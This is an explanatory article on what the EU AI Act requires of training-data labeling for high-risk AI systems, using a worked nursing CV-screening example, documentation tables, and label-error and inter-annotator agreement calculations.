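# What the EU AI Act requires of data labeling, and what practitioners report doing

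## What are training labels, and which of them does the EU AI Act cover?

A training label is the answer attached to a piece of data so that a machine-learning model can learn to predict it. For example, the label might be "benign" for a photograph of a mole, the transcript for a recorded phone call, or whether the borrower later repaid for a loan application. Attaching these answers is called labeling, or annotation. The EU's AI Act requires companies that build certain "high-risk" AI systems to govern how they label their data and to keep records of the labeling. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and don't apply to most AI systems.

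### How a model learns from labels

Suppose a company wants software that sorts applications for nursing jobs. It collects 10,000 old applications and asks experienced recruiters to mark each one "suitable" or "not suitable" for an interview. Four rows of the result might look like this:

| Years of experience | Valid nursing licence | Can work nights | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | yes | suitable |
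| 0 | yes | no | not suitable |
| 11 | no | yes | not suitable |
| 2 | yes | yes | suitable |

Learning from examples of this kind is called supervised learning. A very simple model multiplies each of the three inputs by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability *p* that the label is "suitable". The weights start out arbitrary. For each application, the training software computes a penalty called the loss, which is −log *p* if the label is "suitable" and −log(1 − *p*) if it is "not suitable". With *p* at 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 if the label is "suitable" and about 2.3 if it is "not suitable". The software adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, and repeats this many times. A large neural network may have billions of weights instead of three, but the labels still enter the calculation through the loss.

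That calculation does not test whether a label is reliable. If the recruiters habitually marked down candidates with career gaps, a model given employment dates will lower its loss by marking them down too.

Developers might use 8,000 of the 10,000 applications for training and hold back 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The Act's definitions of these three sets, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, are close to how engineers use the terms. Training data are for fitting the model's weights. Validation data are for evaluating the trained system and tuning settings that training does not change, such as how many rounds to run before the model begins to memorize its examples. They may be part of the training set. Testing data are for an independent check of performance before the system goes on the market.

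A model learns to reproduce the labels in the training set, and developers then measure its accuracy against the labels in the test set. If a developer reports 92% accuracy, the model's output matched the label on 920 of the 1,000 test applications, so errors in those labels make the figure less reliable. Engineers use "ground truth" for the labels that a project treats as correct, whether or not they are.

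### From a list of classes to a released dataset

A labeling project usually begins by defining the classes, which are the permitted answers. In the nursing example, the recruiters may want a third class for applications that are too incomplete to judge. The project team then writes a labeling guideline, the instructions that annotators (the people who attach the labels) follow in doubtful cases. For example, annotators may need to know whether two years of half-time work counts as two years of experience or one, and whether a licence that expires next month is valid. Without a written rule, each annotator will decide alone, and they will probably decide differently.

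The annotators, who may work for the company or a supplier, then label the items. Sometimes a model generates draft labels or the final ones. Model-generated labels that developers use to train a model are called pseudo-labels.

The next step is review, which often involves having two people label the same sample independently and measuring their inter-annotator agreement, or how often they chose the same label. The raw percentage overstates their consistency, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two recruiters agree on 170 of 200 applications (85%) and each marks 30% of them "suitable", the agreement expected by chance is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about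 0.64.

The team needs to resolve the 30 applications on which the two recruiters differ, and the disagreements probably have more than one cause. If a recruiter overlooked an expired licence, the result is a label error, meaning a label that is wrong by the project's own definition. If the guideline doesn't cover half-time work, the recruiters may have disagreed reasonably, and the remedy is a better guideline. Correction can therefore send a project back several steps, because a new rule may require the team to revisit thousands of items labeled under the old one.

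At release, the team freezes a version of the dataset. In a well-run project, the team also records which guideline applied, who labeled what and what changed afterwards. These records provide traceability, the ability to follow data and labels from their origin, through every change, to the model trained on them.

### Other things called labels

Much of the European discussion of "AI labels" is about labels on the output of AI systems, which Article 50 of the Act covers. *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (European Commission, 2026) calls this the "marking and labelling of AI-generated content". Companies that build generative systems must add machine-readable marks to the output, and organisations that use these systems must tell people when they are looking at a deep fake, or at AI-written text on a matter of public interest that no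 human has reviewed. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, with the marking duty deferred to 2 December for systems already on the market. Training labels, by contrast, are attached to the data that goes into a system, and the public rarely sees them.

There are also proposals for "AI labels" that would grade a finished system for its buyers, like the energy label on a refrigerator. The Act contains no such grade. The closest thing in it is the CE marking, which the company behind a high-risk system uses to indicate that the system meets the legal requirements.

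### Which systems are high-risk

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it. A company's duties depend on its role and on the purpose of its system. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in a professional capacity. The firm that sells the nursing software is a provider, and the hospital that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Providers have most of the duties for high-risk systems, including those on data.

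The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The second covers high-risk systems, which are legal but carry the strictest duties. These duties extend to labeling, because the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page lists "annotation, labelling" among the data practices that need proper governance. The third level covers systems with transparency duties under Article 50, and the fourth covers everything else, for which the Act prescribes very little. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

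A system can reach the high-risk level by two routes, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out. One is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
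- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) points out that only specific uses within each area count as high-risk. The Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example, so the nursing system qualifies, but a chatbot that answers staff questions about the canteen would not. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that, under certain conditions, pose no significant risk of harm. A provider who relies on this exemption must document its assessment of that risk before release, and national authorities can ask to see it.

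An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that product requires assessment by an independent body. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. Some of these laws let manufacturers avoid the outside assessment by following harmonised standards, European technical standards that give a presumption of conformity once they are cited in the Official Journal. According to Jones Day, the draft guidelines still treat the AI in such products as high-risk.

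The 2026 amendment narrowed this product route. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes features that serve only convenience or efficiency. A component whose failure would endanger people still counts. The amendment also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which also covers cars and aircraft. Article 10 does not apply directly to Section B products; corresponding requirements are to be added to their own sectoral laws. For Section A products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where sectoral rules already protect people equally well, and it may then limit duties under the Act, including the data duties in Article 10.

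Most AI systems are not high-risk, so Article 10 does not cover the labels used to train them. In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets* found a higher share among German startups, but it counted companies with at least one high-risk use rather than individual applications. Researchers classified 2,451 uses from the public descriptions of 628 companies with the help of a language model, and legal experts reviewed the results. Of the 559 companies they could classify, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use.

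That does not quite refute the Commission's estimate. The institute classed each company by its riskiest use, which gives a higher figure than counting applications would, and it did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption. It also left out 69 companies that it could not classify, but even if all of them were high-risk, the share would be only about a third.

In the institute's borderline cases, software that plans shifts from predicted customer flow may be low-risk, while software that plans them from the characteristics of individual employees can easily be high-risk. Document analysis may be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing. The same labels can therefore fall inside or outside the Act depending on what the provider intends the system to do. This is awkward for an annotation supplier, or for a team that builds a dataset before anyone has settled on a product.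 Among the 111 generative AI startups in the sample, 66 had transparency duties as their highest tier and 14 were high-risk, so for that group "labeling under the AI Act" will more often refer to Article 50 than to Article 10.

### When the duties begin

No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. It was originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, and all the rules were to apply by August 2027. The European Union's amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Lawmakers said the delay was needed mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a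 briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

If a provider lawfully places at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, further units need not meet the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The cut-off depends on when the system reaches the market, and Article 10 makes no exception for old data. A CV sorter first sold in November 2027 can keep its existing labels for years, but one first sold in January 2028 will need labels that satisfy the Act, including any that annotators attached in 2025, perhaps without keeping records.

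Where the data are personal, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, applies alongside the Act. It already applies to both low-risk and high-risk systems. The nursing applications are personal data, and so is the label "not suitable" once it is attached to an identifiable applicant. The company therefore needs a legal basis for using the applications to train a model, must show annotators only what the task requires, and must respect applicants' rights, such as access to their data. The Act leaves these obligations in place, with narrow exceptions. One is the new Article 4a, which allows providers of high-risk systems to process especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, are inadequate for the purpose. They must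 delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, and no other party may have access to them. That last condition seems to rule out sending such data to an outside labeling firm.

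## What does the Act require of labels and of the records about them?

A provider of a high-risk system must manage how its data are labeled, keep the labels as free of errors as it can, examine them for bias, and describe the labeling in a file that it keeps for ten years. The provider chooses the method. The Act does not define "label", set a maximum error rate, or require a second annotator.

### Labeling in Article 10(2)

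In the European Commission's current text, Article 10(2) requires data management practices that are "appropriate for the intended purpose" of the system, and lists eight matters, (a) to (h), that they must cover. *Data Governance*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, points out that Article 10 has no comprehensive definition of data governance, so providers have to work from the list.

According to the marked-up copy in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, as specified in the instructions and technical documentation but also in promotional and sales materials. A brochure can therefore change which labels are good enough. If a company sells software that picks out moles for a dermatologist to examine, labels meaning "worth a closer look" may be enough. If the company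 claims in its brochure that the software detects melanoma, it will probably need labels based on biopsies.

Only point (c) mentions labeling. It covers the operations that prepare data for use, and its examples include "annotation", "labelling", cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation. The Act does not explain how annotation differs from labeling or what doing either well would involve. It also does not mention written guidelines or review steps, though these are the obvious ways to comply. Point (c) still applies after the first round of labeling. If a team changes its guideline and relabels 3,000 items, that is an update, and the provider needs a practice for it.

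The *Data and data governance guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, is not binding and predates the 2026 amendment. It describes four ways to get labels: in-house experts, hired outside experts, crowdsourcing on online platforms, and automatic rules. For automatic labeling, it recommends that people check a random and representative sample, and that the provider review the rules if those people would have labeled a significant number of the items differently. It also warns that crowdsourcing gives attackers an opportunity to poison the training data.

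The Spanish guide treats labeling as a step for providers whose sources do not already contain labels. Many sources already do, such as a bank's records of which borrowers repaid or a hospital's records of which job applicants its recruiters liked. A company that trains on such records may never employ an annotator, and the other points of Article 10(2) then matter more than point (c).

Point (b) covers where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting it. The bank recorded repayments for its accounts, so its definition of "repaid" may not be suitable for training a model. Point (a) covers design choices, such as which classes to use. Point (e) requires an assessment of whether the provider has enough suitable data, including enough labeled examples of each class.

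Point (d) requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent". This is probably the hardest point to meet for labels, because a label is often a stand-in for something else. For example, a lender wants to know whether a new applicant would repay, but its archive has repayment labels only for people who got a loan. A model trained on that archive learns about applicants whom earlier loan officers trusted. Checking the labels will not reveal this problem, because every label can be correct by the project's own definition even if that definition doesn't cover what the lender wants to know.

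AESIA links point (d) to a short step in which the provider identifies the information its system needs. In its example, an insulin pump needs data such as blood sugar and heart rate. This reading seems too narrow, because the wording of (d) requires an account of what the labels measure, which a list of inputs does not provide.

Point (f) requires the provider to examine its data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Point (g) requires it to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it identifies. A skew that is unlikely to have any of these effects is outside (f). For example, if annotators of factory images tend to overlook scratches on blue parts, the provider has a quality problem that (f) probably doesn't cover.

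Point (f) singles out cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This can easily happen through labels. Suppose a hospital's recruiters see the model's score before they decide on an application, and the provider later uses their decisions as labels for the next version. The new model will then learn partly from the old model's scores, even though every label is attributed to a person.

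AESIA's guide gives an example in which a company trains a promotion system on records of management posts from 1900 to 2000, when nearly everyone promoted was a man. The guide treats these data as imbalanced but free of errors. This distinction is useful because a provider who looks only for wrong labels would find nothing to fix. According to the guide, whether to correct the imbalance depends on the context, but (g) requires appropriate measures if the imbalance is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

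Finally, point (h) requires the provider to identify gaps and shortcomings that prevent compliance, and how it can address them. These gaps include missing labels and can also include missing information about the labels, such as a guideline that nobody saved.

### Errors, representativeness and local setting

Article 10(3) requires datasets to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and "to the best extent possible" complete and free of errors, all judged by the system's intended purpose. The Article does not specify how many errors are acceptable. The Commission's non-binding summary above the legal text shortens the requirement to "free of errors", which would be an impossible standard for most datasets.

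Article 10(3) refers only to datasets, but *Recital 67* applies the same standard to datasets "including the labels". A recital explains the purpose of a law and creates no duty by itself, though courts use recitals to interpret the articles. There is little doubt that Article 10(3) covers labels, because a supervised training set consists of inputs and labels, and it would be odd to call the set free of errors if the labels were wrong.

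The meaning of "representative" is less obvious for labels. One plausible reading is that a provider should not take all its labels from one narrow source if that source judges differently from others. For instance, if a single recruiter in the capital judged all the applications in a dataset, the labels would not be representative even if the applications came from every region of the country.

The datasets must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends to use the system. A provider may meet these standards with a combination of datasets, so it can supplement a small set of labels with a set from another source. It would then have to check that the label "suitable" meant the same thing in both.

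Article 10(4) requires datasets to take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. Labels, like inputs, can suit one setting and be wrong for another. For example, a recruiter in one country may mark a foreign nursing licence "not valid", but the same application would need a different label in a country that recognises the licence.

According to *Recital 67*, the duty to keep data complete should not stop providers from using techniques that protect privacy, so a company can remove names from applications before annotators see them without making its dataset incomplete under the Act. The recital also allows providers to use outside firms that offer certified compliance services, including checks on dataset integrity, as long as the data meet the Act's requirements.

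Under Article 10(6), a high-risk system that involves no model training has to meet these standards only for its testing data, including the labels in that data.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

A provider cannot detect some biases in labels without sensitive data about the people in the dataset. To find out whether recruiters marked down applicants of a particular ethnic origin, a company needs to know the applicants' ethnic origin, which the GDPR generally forbids it to process. Article 10(5) of the original Act contained an exception. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that it allowed providers to collect sensitive data to fulfil their new duty to examine datasets for bias. The 2026 amendment deleted Article 10(5) and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. Older guides, including the Spanish one, still cite Article 10(5).

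The exception applies to the GDPR's special categories of personal data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists them: health, genetic data, sex life, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, religious and philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, and biometric data used to identify people. Sex and age are not on the list, so a provider can compare the labels of men and women without relying on Article 4a, although it still needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR.

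ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* also requires technical limits on re-use of the sensitive data, state-of-the-art security, pseudonymisation, and strict control and documentation of access. The provider must delete the data when the retention period ends, even if it has not finished correcting the bias. It must also record why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

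Under these conditions, the provider will usually keep its findings longer than the data behind them. For example, it can keep a record that recruiters marked 44% of one ethnic group and 31% of another "suitable", but it must delete the column of ethnic origins used to calculate those figures, so nobody can repeat the calculation later.

The amendment also widened the exception. Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) lets deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, use sensitive data under the same conditions, but does not require them to look for bias. A hospital could now use such data to check for bias in nursing software it bought. According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended limiting such use to cases of strict necessity in which the risk from bias was serious enough. The final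 text requires strict necessity in all cases.

### What providers must write down, and for how long

Providers have to record their labeling in both the technical documentation, which covers one system, and the quality management system, which covers how the company works.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that Article 11 requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before placing the system on the market and to keep it up to date. It adds that smaller firms may use a simplified form, which the Commission is to issue. The documentation must contain at least the elements in Annex IV and, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* puts it, "demonstrate compliance" with the Act. A provider must therefore include some evidence for each of the Article 10 requirements above, even where Annex IV has no matching entry.

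Annex IV mentions labeling once. In the pre-amendment text on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, point 2(d) calls for datasheets, which are structured descriptions of a dataset. These must cover the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected the data, and "labelling procedures (e.g. for supervised learning)". The text gives no further detail, so one provider might attach a 60-page guideline and its review statistics, while the wording does not clearly rule out another writing only two paragraphs.

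Several other entries in Annex IV bear on labels without mentioning them:

- Point 2(a) covers the use of pre-trained systems and third-party tools, which would include a model that drafted the labels.
- Point 2(b) covers the main classification choices, the assumptions behind the design, and what the system is designed to optimise for.
- Point 2(g) covers the validation and testing data and their main characteristics, the accuracy measures, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.
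- Point 3 includes the system's accuracy for specific groups of people.

The entry on training data mentions labeling procedures, but the entry on testing data does not, even though a reported accuracy of 92% means little unless the reader knows where the test labels came from. A careful provider would describe the labeling of both, since Article 10 applies to both and the provider would have trouble demonstrating compliance without those descriptions.

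The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists what a company's quality management system must include. Point 1(f) requires documented systems and procedures for data operations, including "data labelling", that are carried out before release and for the purpose of release. Point 1(k) requires procedures for record-keeping. Point 1(m) requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff, so, taken with 1(f), somebody at the company has to be responsible for labels.

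A ten-person start-up can have simpler procedures than a multinational, because Article 17(2) makes implementation proportionate to the provider's size. Since the amendment, it mentions small mid-caps (firms somewhat too large to count as small or medium-sized) as well as smaller companies. All these companies must still reach the level of protection that the Act requires. If a bank complies with the internal-governance rules in EU financial services law, the Act treats most of Article 17 as fulfilled, including the point on labeling, but Article 10 and Annex IV still apply to the bank's credit-scoring model.

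According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, the provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality-system documentation, the EU declaration of conformity and any decisions by outside assessment bodies for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. If a system with labels from 2025 goes on sale in January 2028, the provider must keep its account of those labels until January 2038.

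Article 18 requires a provider to keep the description of its labels for ten years, but not the labels themselves or the rest of the datasets. The GDPR may require personal data in them to be deleted much sooner. Article 74 of the AI Act entitles market surveillance authorities to see the training, validation and testing datasets where they need to, but they can do so only if the datasets still exist.

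Article 12, titled "Record-keeping", covers logs that the system generates automatically while it runs. Taylor Wessing reports that these must be kept for at least six months. Such a log might show when the nursing software scored an application and what score it gave, but it would not show who labeled the training applications or whether anyone changed a label afterwards. No article of the Act expressly requires a history of each individual label.

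Under Article 99, as adopted in 2024, the maximum fine for breaching these provider duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This could apply to a provider who invents a labeling procedure after the labeling is done.

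### General-purpose models

Large language models are also trained on labels, such as paid workers' judgments of which of two answers is better. Article 10 does not apply to a general-purpose model as such. Its provider has separate documentation duties under Article 53 and Annex XI, which have applied since August 2025. Annex XI, which DATUREX reproduces, requires the provider to document how it obtained, selected and curated its data. It gives cleaning and filtering as examples of curation but does not mention annotation.

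The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance. Its Model Documentation Form has an entry on how the provider obtained and selected its data, including the "methods and resources used to annotate data". That entry also covers synthetic data and the rights to data from third parties, and its recommended length is 300 words, so a company that employed thousands of annotators could describe their work in a few sentences.

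The EU's AI Office can request this entry, for itself or on behalf of national authorities. Companies that build products on the model do not automatically receive it. They do receive a general description of how the provider processed its data, and can ask for further information they need to comply with the Act themselves. Signatories to the Code have committed to answering these requests within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances and subject to the protection of trade secrets. They have also committed to keeping earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. Providers of free and open-source models that meet the Act's conditions are exempt from these commitments, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk.

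If the nursing-software company fine-tunes such a model on its own labeled applications, Article 10 applies to those applications. The company must also describe in its file how it used the pre-trained model, but it may know little about the labels used to train that model.

### The file for a CV-screening system

Suppose that this company obtains 10,000 old applications from three German hospitals instead of paying recruiters to label its own 10,000 nursing applications afresh. The hospitals made their decisions between 2018 and 2024, and eleven recruiters marked the applications "suitable" or "unsuitable" for an interview at the time. Two of the hospitals had written criteria and the third did not. 600 of the applications have no recorded decision. The company plans to start selling the software to hospitals across Germany in January 2028.

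To show that these labels comply, its documentation would need to contain roughly the following:

| Provision | What the company would need to record about the labels |
|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(a); Annex IV, 2(b) | Why it uses two classes, and why it chose recruiters' decisions as labels instead of, for example, later performance in the job |
| Article 10(2)(b) | Which hospitals and years the decisions come from, and that the hospitals made them to fill vacancies |
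| Article 10(2)(c); Annex IV, 2(d) | Who decided, with what criteria, and whether they saw names or photographs; how the company turned hospital records such as "reserve list" into one of the two labels |
| Article 10(2)(d) | That "suitable" means a recruiter wanted to interview the person, and why the company assumes that this is a fair guide to suitability for the job |
| Article 10(2)(e) | How many labels of each class there are per hospital, and why that is enough |
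| Article 10(2)(f) | How often recruiters chose "suitable" for different groups, and whether future recruiters will see the model's score before making decisions that become new labels |
| Article 10(2)(g) | What the company did about any bias it found, such as having some applications judged again with names and dates hidden |
| Article 10(2)(h) | The 600 missing decisions and the third hospital's missing criteria, and how the company dealt with them |
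| Article 10(3), with Recital 67 | How it looked for wrong labels, what it found, and why the remaining errors are acceptable for this purpose |
| Article 10(4) | Whether decisions from these three hospitals are a fair guide for others, such as small rural clinics |
| Article 4a, if used | Why the company needed sensitive data and other data would not do; who had access; when it deleted them |
| Annex IV, 2(g) and 3 | Where the test labels came from, the accuracy overall and by group, and the signed test reports |
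| Article 17 | The company's procedures for acquiring and checking labels, and who is responsible for them |
| Article 18 | No separate entry, but the company must keep the documentation until January 2038 |

Most of the entries are ordinary description that the company could write in a few days if the hospitals cooperate, but three are harder.

While filling in the bias entry, the company may find bias that it has to address. For example, recruiters may have marked 34% of applicants without a career gap "suitable" but only 21% of those with one, and most of the people with gaps may be women who took parental leave. EU law prohibits indirect sex discrimination in recruitment, so point (f) covers this kind of bias. The company doesn't need Article 4a to find it, because sex is not a special category of personal data. Removing employment dates from the model's inputs would help, but the labels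 would still reflect the recruiters' preference, and the model might learn it from other details, such as total years of experience. The company may have to change the labels or give some of them less weight in training.

If the test labels come from the same eleven recruiters, the 92% accuracy figure shows only how often the software agrees with them, not whether they were right. A model that copied their treatment of career gaps perfectly would score higher than one that did not. The company could have a separate panel label the test set under a written guideline, but it would then need to describe that procedure too.

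For the entry on errors, suppose that two current recruiters judge 500 of the third hospital's applications again without seeing the original decisions, and both disagree with the original in 60 cases, or 12%. Because this hospital never wrote down its criteria, the company cannot tell a recruiter's mistake from a change in the standard since 2018. It could report the 12% disagreement as a shortcoming under point (h), write a guideline now and relabel the hospital's applications. It could also drop them, but it would then have fewer labels and only two hospitals to represent all of Germany.

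## How accurate do labels have to be?

A provider that finds 3% of its labels are wrong has to judge whether it complies by interpreting "to the best extent possible" in the error clause of Article 10(3), because there is no threshold to look up. It needs measurements to support its interpretation.

### How the clause changed

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such qualifier and required datasets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), which proposes a documentation format for AI systems, says it was often unclear what this meant in practice. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) criticises the proposal for ignoring what even the largest datasets are like. It adds that a dataset that is free of errors when a company builds a system can later become outdated. For example, if the rules on foreign nursing licences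 change, labels that were correct in 2021 may be wrong in 2028.

A later draft, quoted in Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, required datasets, including their labels, to be "appropriately vetted for errors". Under that wording, a provider that had checked its labels properly could have argued that it complied, whatever the check had found. The final text again sets a standard for the dataset itself, so a check alone is probably not enough. A company that left 300 known errors among its 10,000 labels, when it could correct them in a week, would struggle to argue that the dataset was free of errors to the best extent possible.

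### Best effort, fitness for purpose or state of the art

The most literal reading is that providers must do their best. Stollenwerk's *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023), a guide from a Swedish project, interpreted even the proposed Act this way, although the proposal required data to be "free of errors" without qualification. Its chapter on the Act calls this objective ambitious, because better labels take time and money, and recommends minimising errors through clear guidelines and quality control.

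The trouble with this reading is that it gives no stopping point. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) objects to a similar duty, to reduce the risks of medical devices "as far as possible", because a company can always take one more measure. Similarly, a provider can always pay another annotator to go through the labels again.

Another reading, based on the words "in view of the intended purpose" at the end of the clause, is that labels must be good enough for what the system will do. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* gives the reasoning, though it discusses input data in general. Random flaws, such as lens flare in photographs, are critical in a self-driving car, where the margin for error is small. They matter much less if the system only makes recommendations and a person decides. The paper also distinguishes errors that bias a model's results from errors that only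 make them more variable. On this view, the nursing-software company could tolerate some random labeling errors, but not errors that consistently work against one group of applicants.

The phrase "in view of the intended purpose" could qualify only the word "complete", but the broader reading seems better because Article 10(2) also requires data practices to suit the intended purpose. The broader reading can sometimes be stricter. For example, if software that claims to detect melanoma needs labels based on biopsies, a dermatologist's judgment of a photograph is not good enough, however careful it is.

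A third possibility is to compare the provider with other competent developers. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes this approach for a related duty on the accuracy of the finished system. The Act sets no metric or threshold for that accuracy. Providers must assess whether the system performs acceptably for its purpose, and Recital 74 ties that assessment to the general state of the art. The text of Article 10 doesn't extend this comparison to labels, but doing so would limit what counts as "possible".

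That limit would be imprecise. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* calls "state of the art" so vague that it is circular, because it is unclear whether technical standards have to follow the state of the art or define it. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, calls the requirements of Article 10(3) reasonable but objects that the Act doesn't indicate how to meet them in practice. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide that guidance, but none on data had appeared by October 2026.

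How the requirement is read affects how much work a provider has to do. At one minute per application, a second pass over 10,000 labels takes about 170 hours. If providers must do their best, they should probably do the second pass. If labels only have to be fit for the intended purpose, a provider can first check whether the errors change who gets an interview. If the standard is the state of the art, it can check whether comparable companies label everything twice. The most workable approach is probably to use the intended purpose to decide which errors matter and the state of the art to decide which corrections are possible. No court has ruled on this, and none is likely to before the duties apply.

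### Slips, disagreements and wrong measures

All of these readings depend on people recognising errors, which they often can't do because a bad label can come from a slip, a real disagreement about an ambiguous item, or a decision to record the wrong thing.

| What went wrong | Example | Main provisions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator overlooks an expired licence | Article 10(3), the error clause; 10(2)(c), on labeling and cleaning | Correct the label |
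| Disagreement | Two recruiters differ on whether work in a care home counts as nursing experience, and the guideline is silent | Article 10(2)(a), on design choices such as the classes; 10(2)(c) | Write a rule, add a class or keep both answers |
| Wrong measure | The label records whom a hospital chose in the past, but the company wants to predict ability | Article 10(2)(d), on what the data are supposed to measure; 10(2)(f) and (g) if the choices were biased; "relevant" in 10(3) | Use a different label |

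The error clause fits the slip best. In the disagreement, neither label is an error until the company writes a rule. Once the company decides that care-home work counts, every label that ignores such work becomes an error, and the measured error rate rises even though the data haven't changed. A provider with a vague guideline can therefore report fewer errors than one with a precise guideline. Point (h), which covers shortcomings in the data, is a reason not to keep a guideline vague for this purpose.

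*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) shows the problem on a large scale. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages, mostly from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which researchers use to test software that sorts documents into 16 categories. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own. For example, images of bank checks appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget", where they were more common, so the checks under "invoice" counted as errors.

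Seven student volunteers then reviewed every page over about two years, and the project lead went through all their doubtful and negative judgments. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. A different category was right for 3.8% of the pages, no category fitted 5.2%, and more than one fitted 1.5%. A further 1.0% stayed unresolved. A team can fix only the 3.8% by replacing one label with another. The other errors require changing the categories or removing pages.

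An audit may find no errors in labels that measure the wrong thing, as with the lender's repayment records. New labels can have a related problem. In an example from Stollenwerk's handbook, annotators rating CVs unintentionally link foreign surnames to less favourable outcomes. This is a bias rather than a slip, because the same annotators would probably give the same label again the next day. Points (f) and (g) deal with bias more directly than the error clause does.

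### What agreement between annotators shows

Inter-annotator agreement is easy to measure because nobody needs to know the right answers. Suppose two annotators, A and B, each rate the same 1,000 CVs:

| | B: suitable | B: unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: suitable | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| A: unsuitable | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

They agree on 900 CVs, so the observed agreement *a* is 0.90. Each of them calls 15% of the CVs suitable. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would both have said "suitable" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of cases and "unsuitable" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%. The agreement expected by chance, *c*, is therefore 0.745. Cohen's kappa is

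κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

If both had called half of the CVs suitable, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa is lower when one class dominates, because two annotators can then agree most of the time by choosing the common answer. The table also shows that B agreed on only 100 of the 150 CVs that A called suitable, a much lower rate than the overall 90%.

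The thresholds for an acceptable kappa are conventions. Larson and Leach measured a Fleiss's kappa (the version for more than two annotators) of 0.74 on a sample of 1,500 pages, and note that this is conventionally called "substantial" agreement. Stollenwerk warns in a handbook that such cut-offs are arbitrary and depend on the task. For example, a kappa of 0.61 may be good enough for sorting film reviews but too low for deciding who gets an interview.

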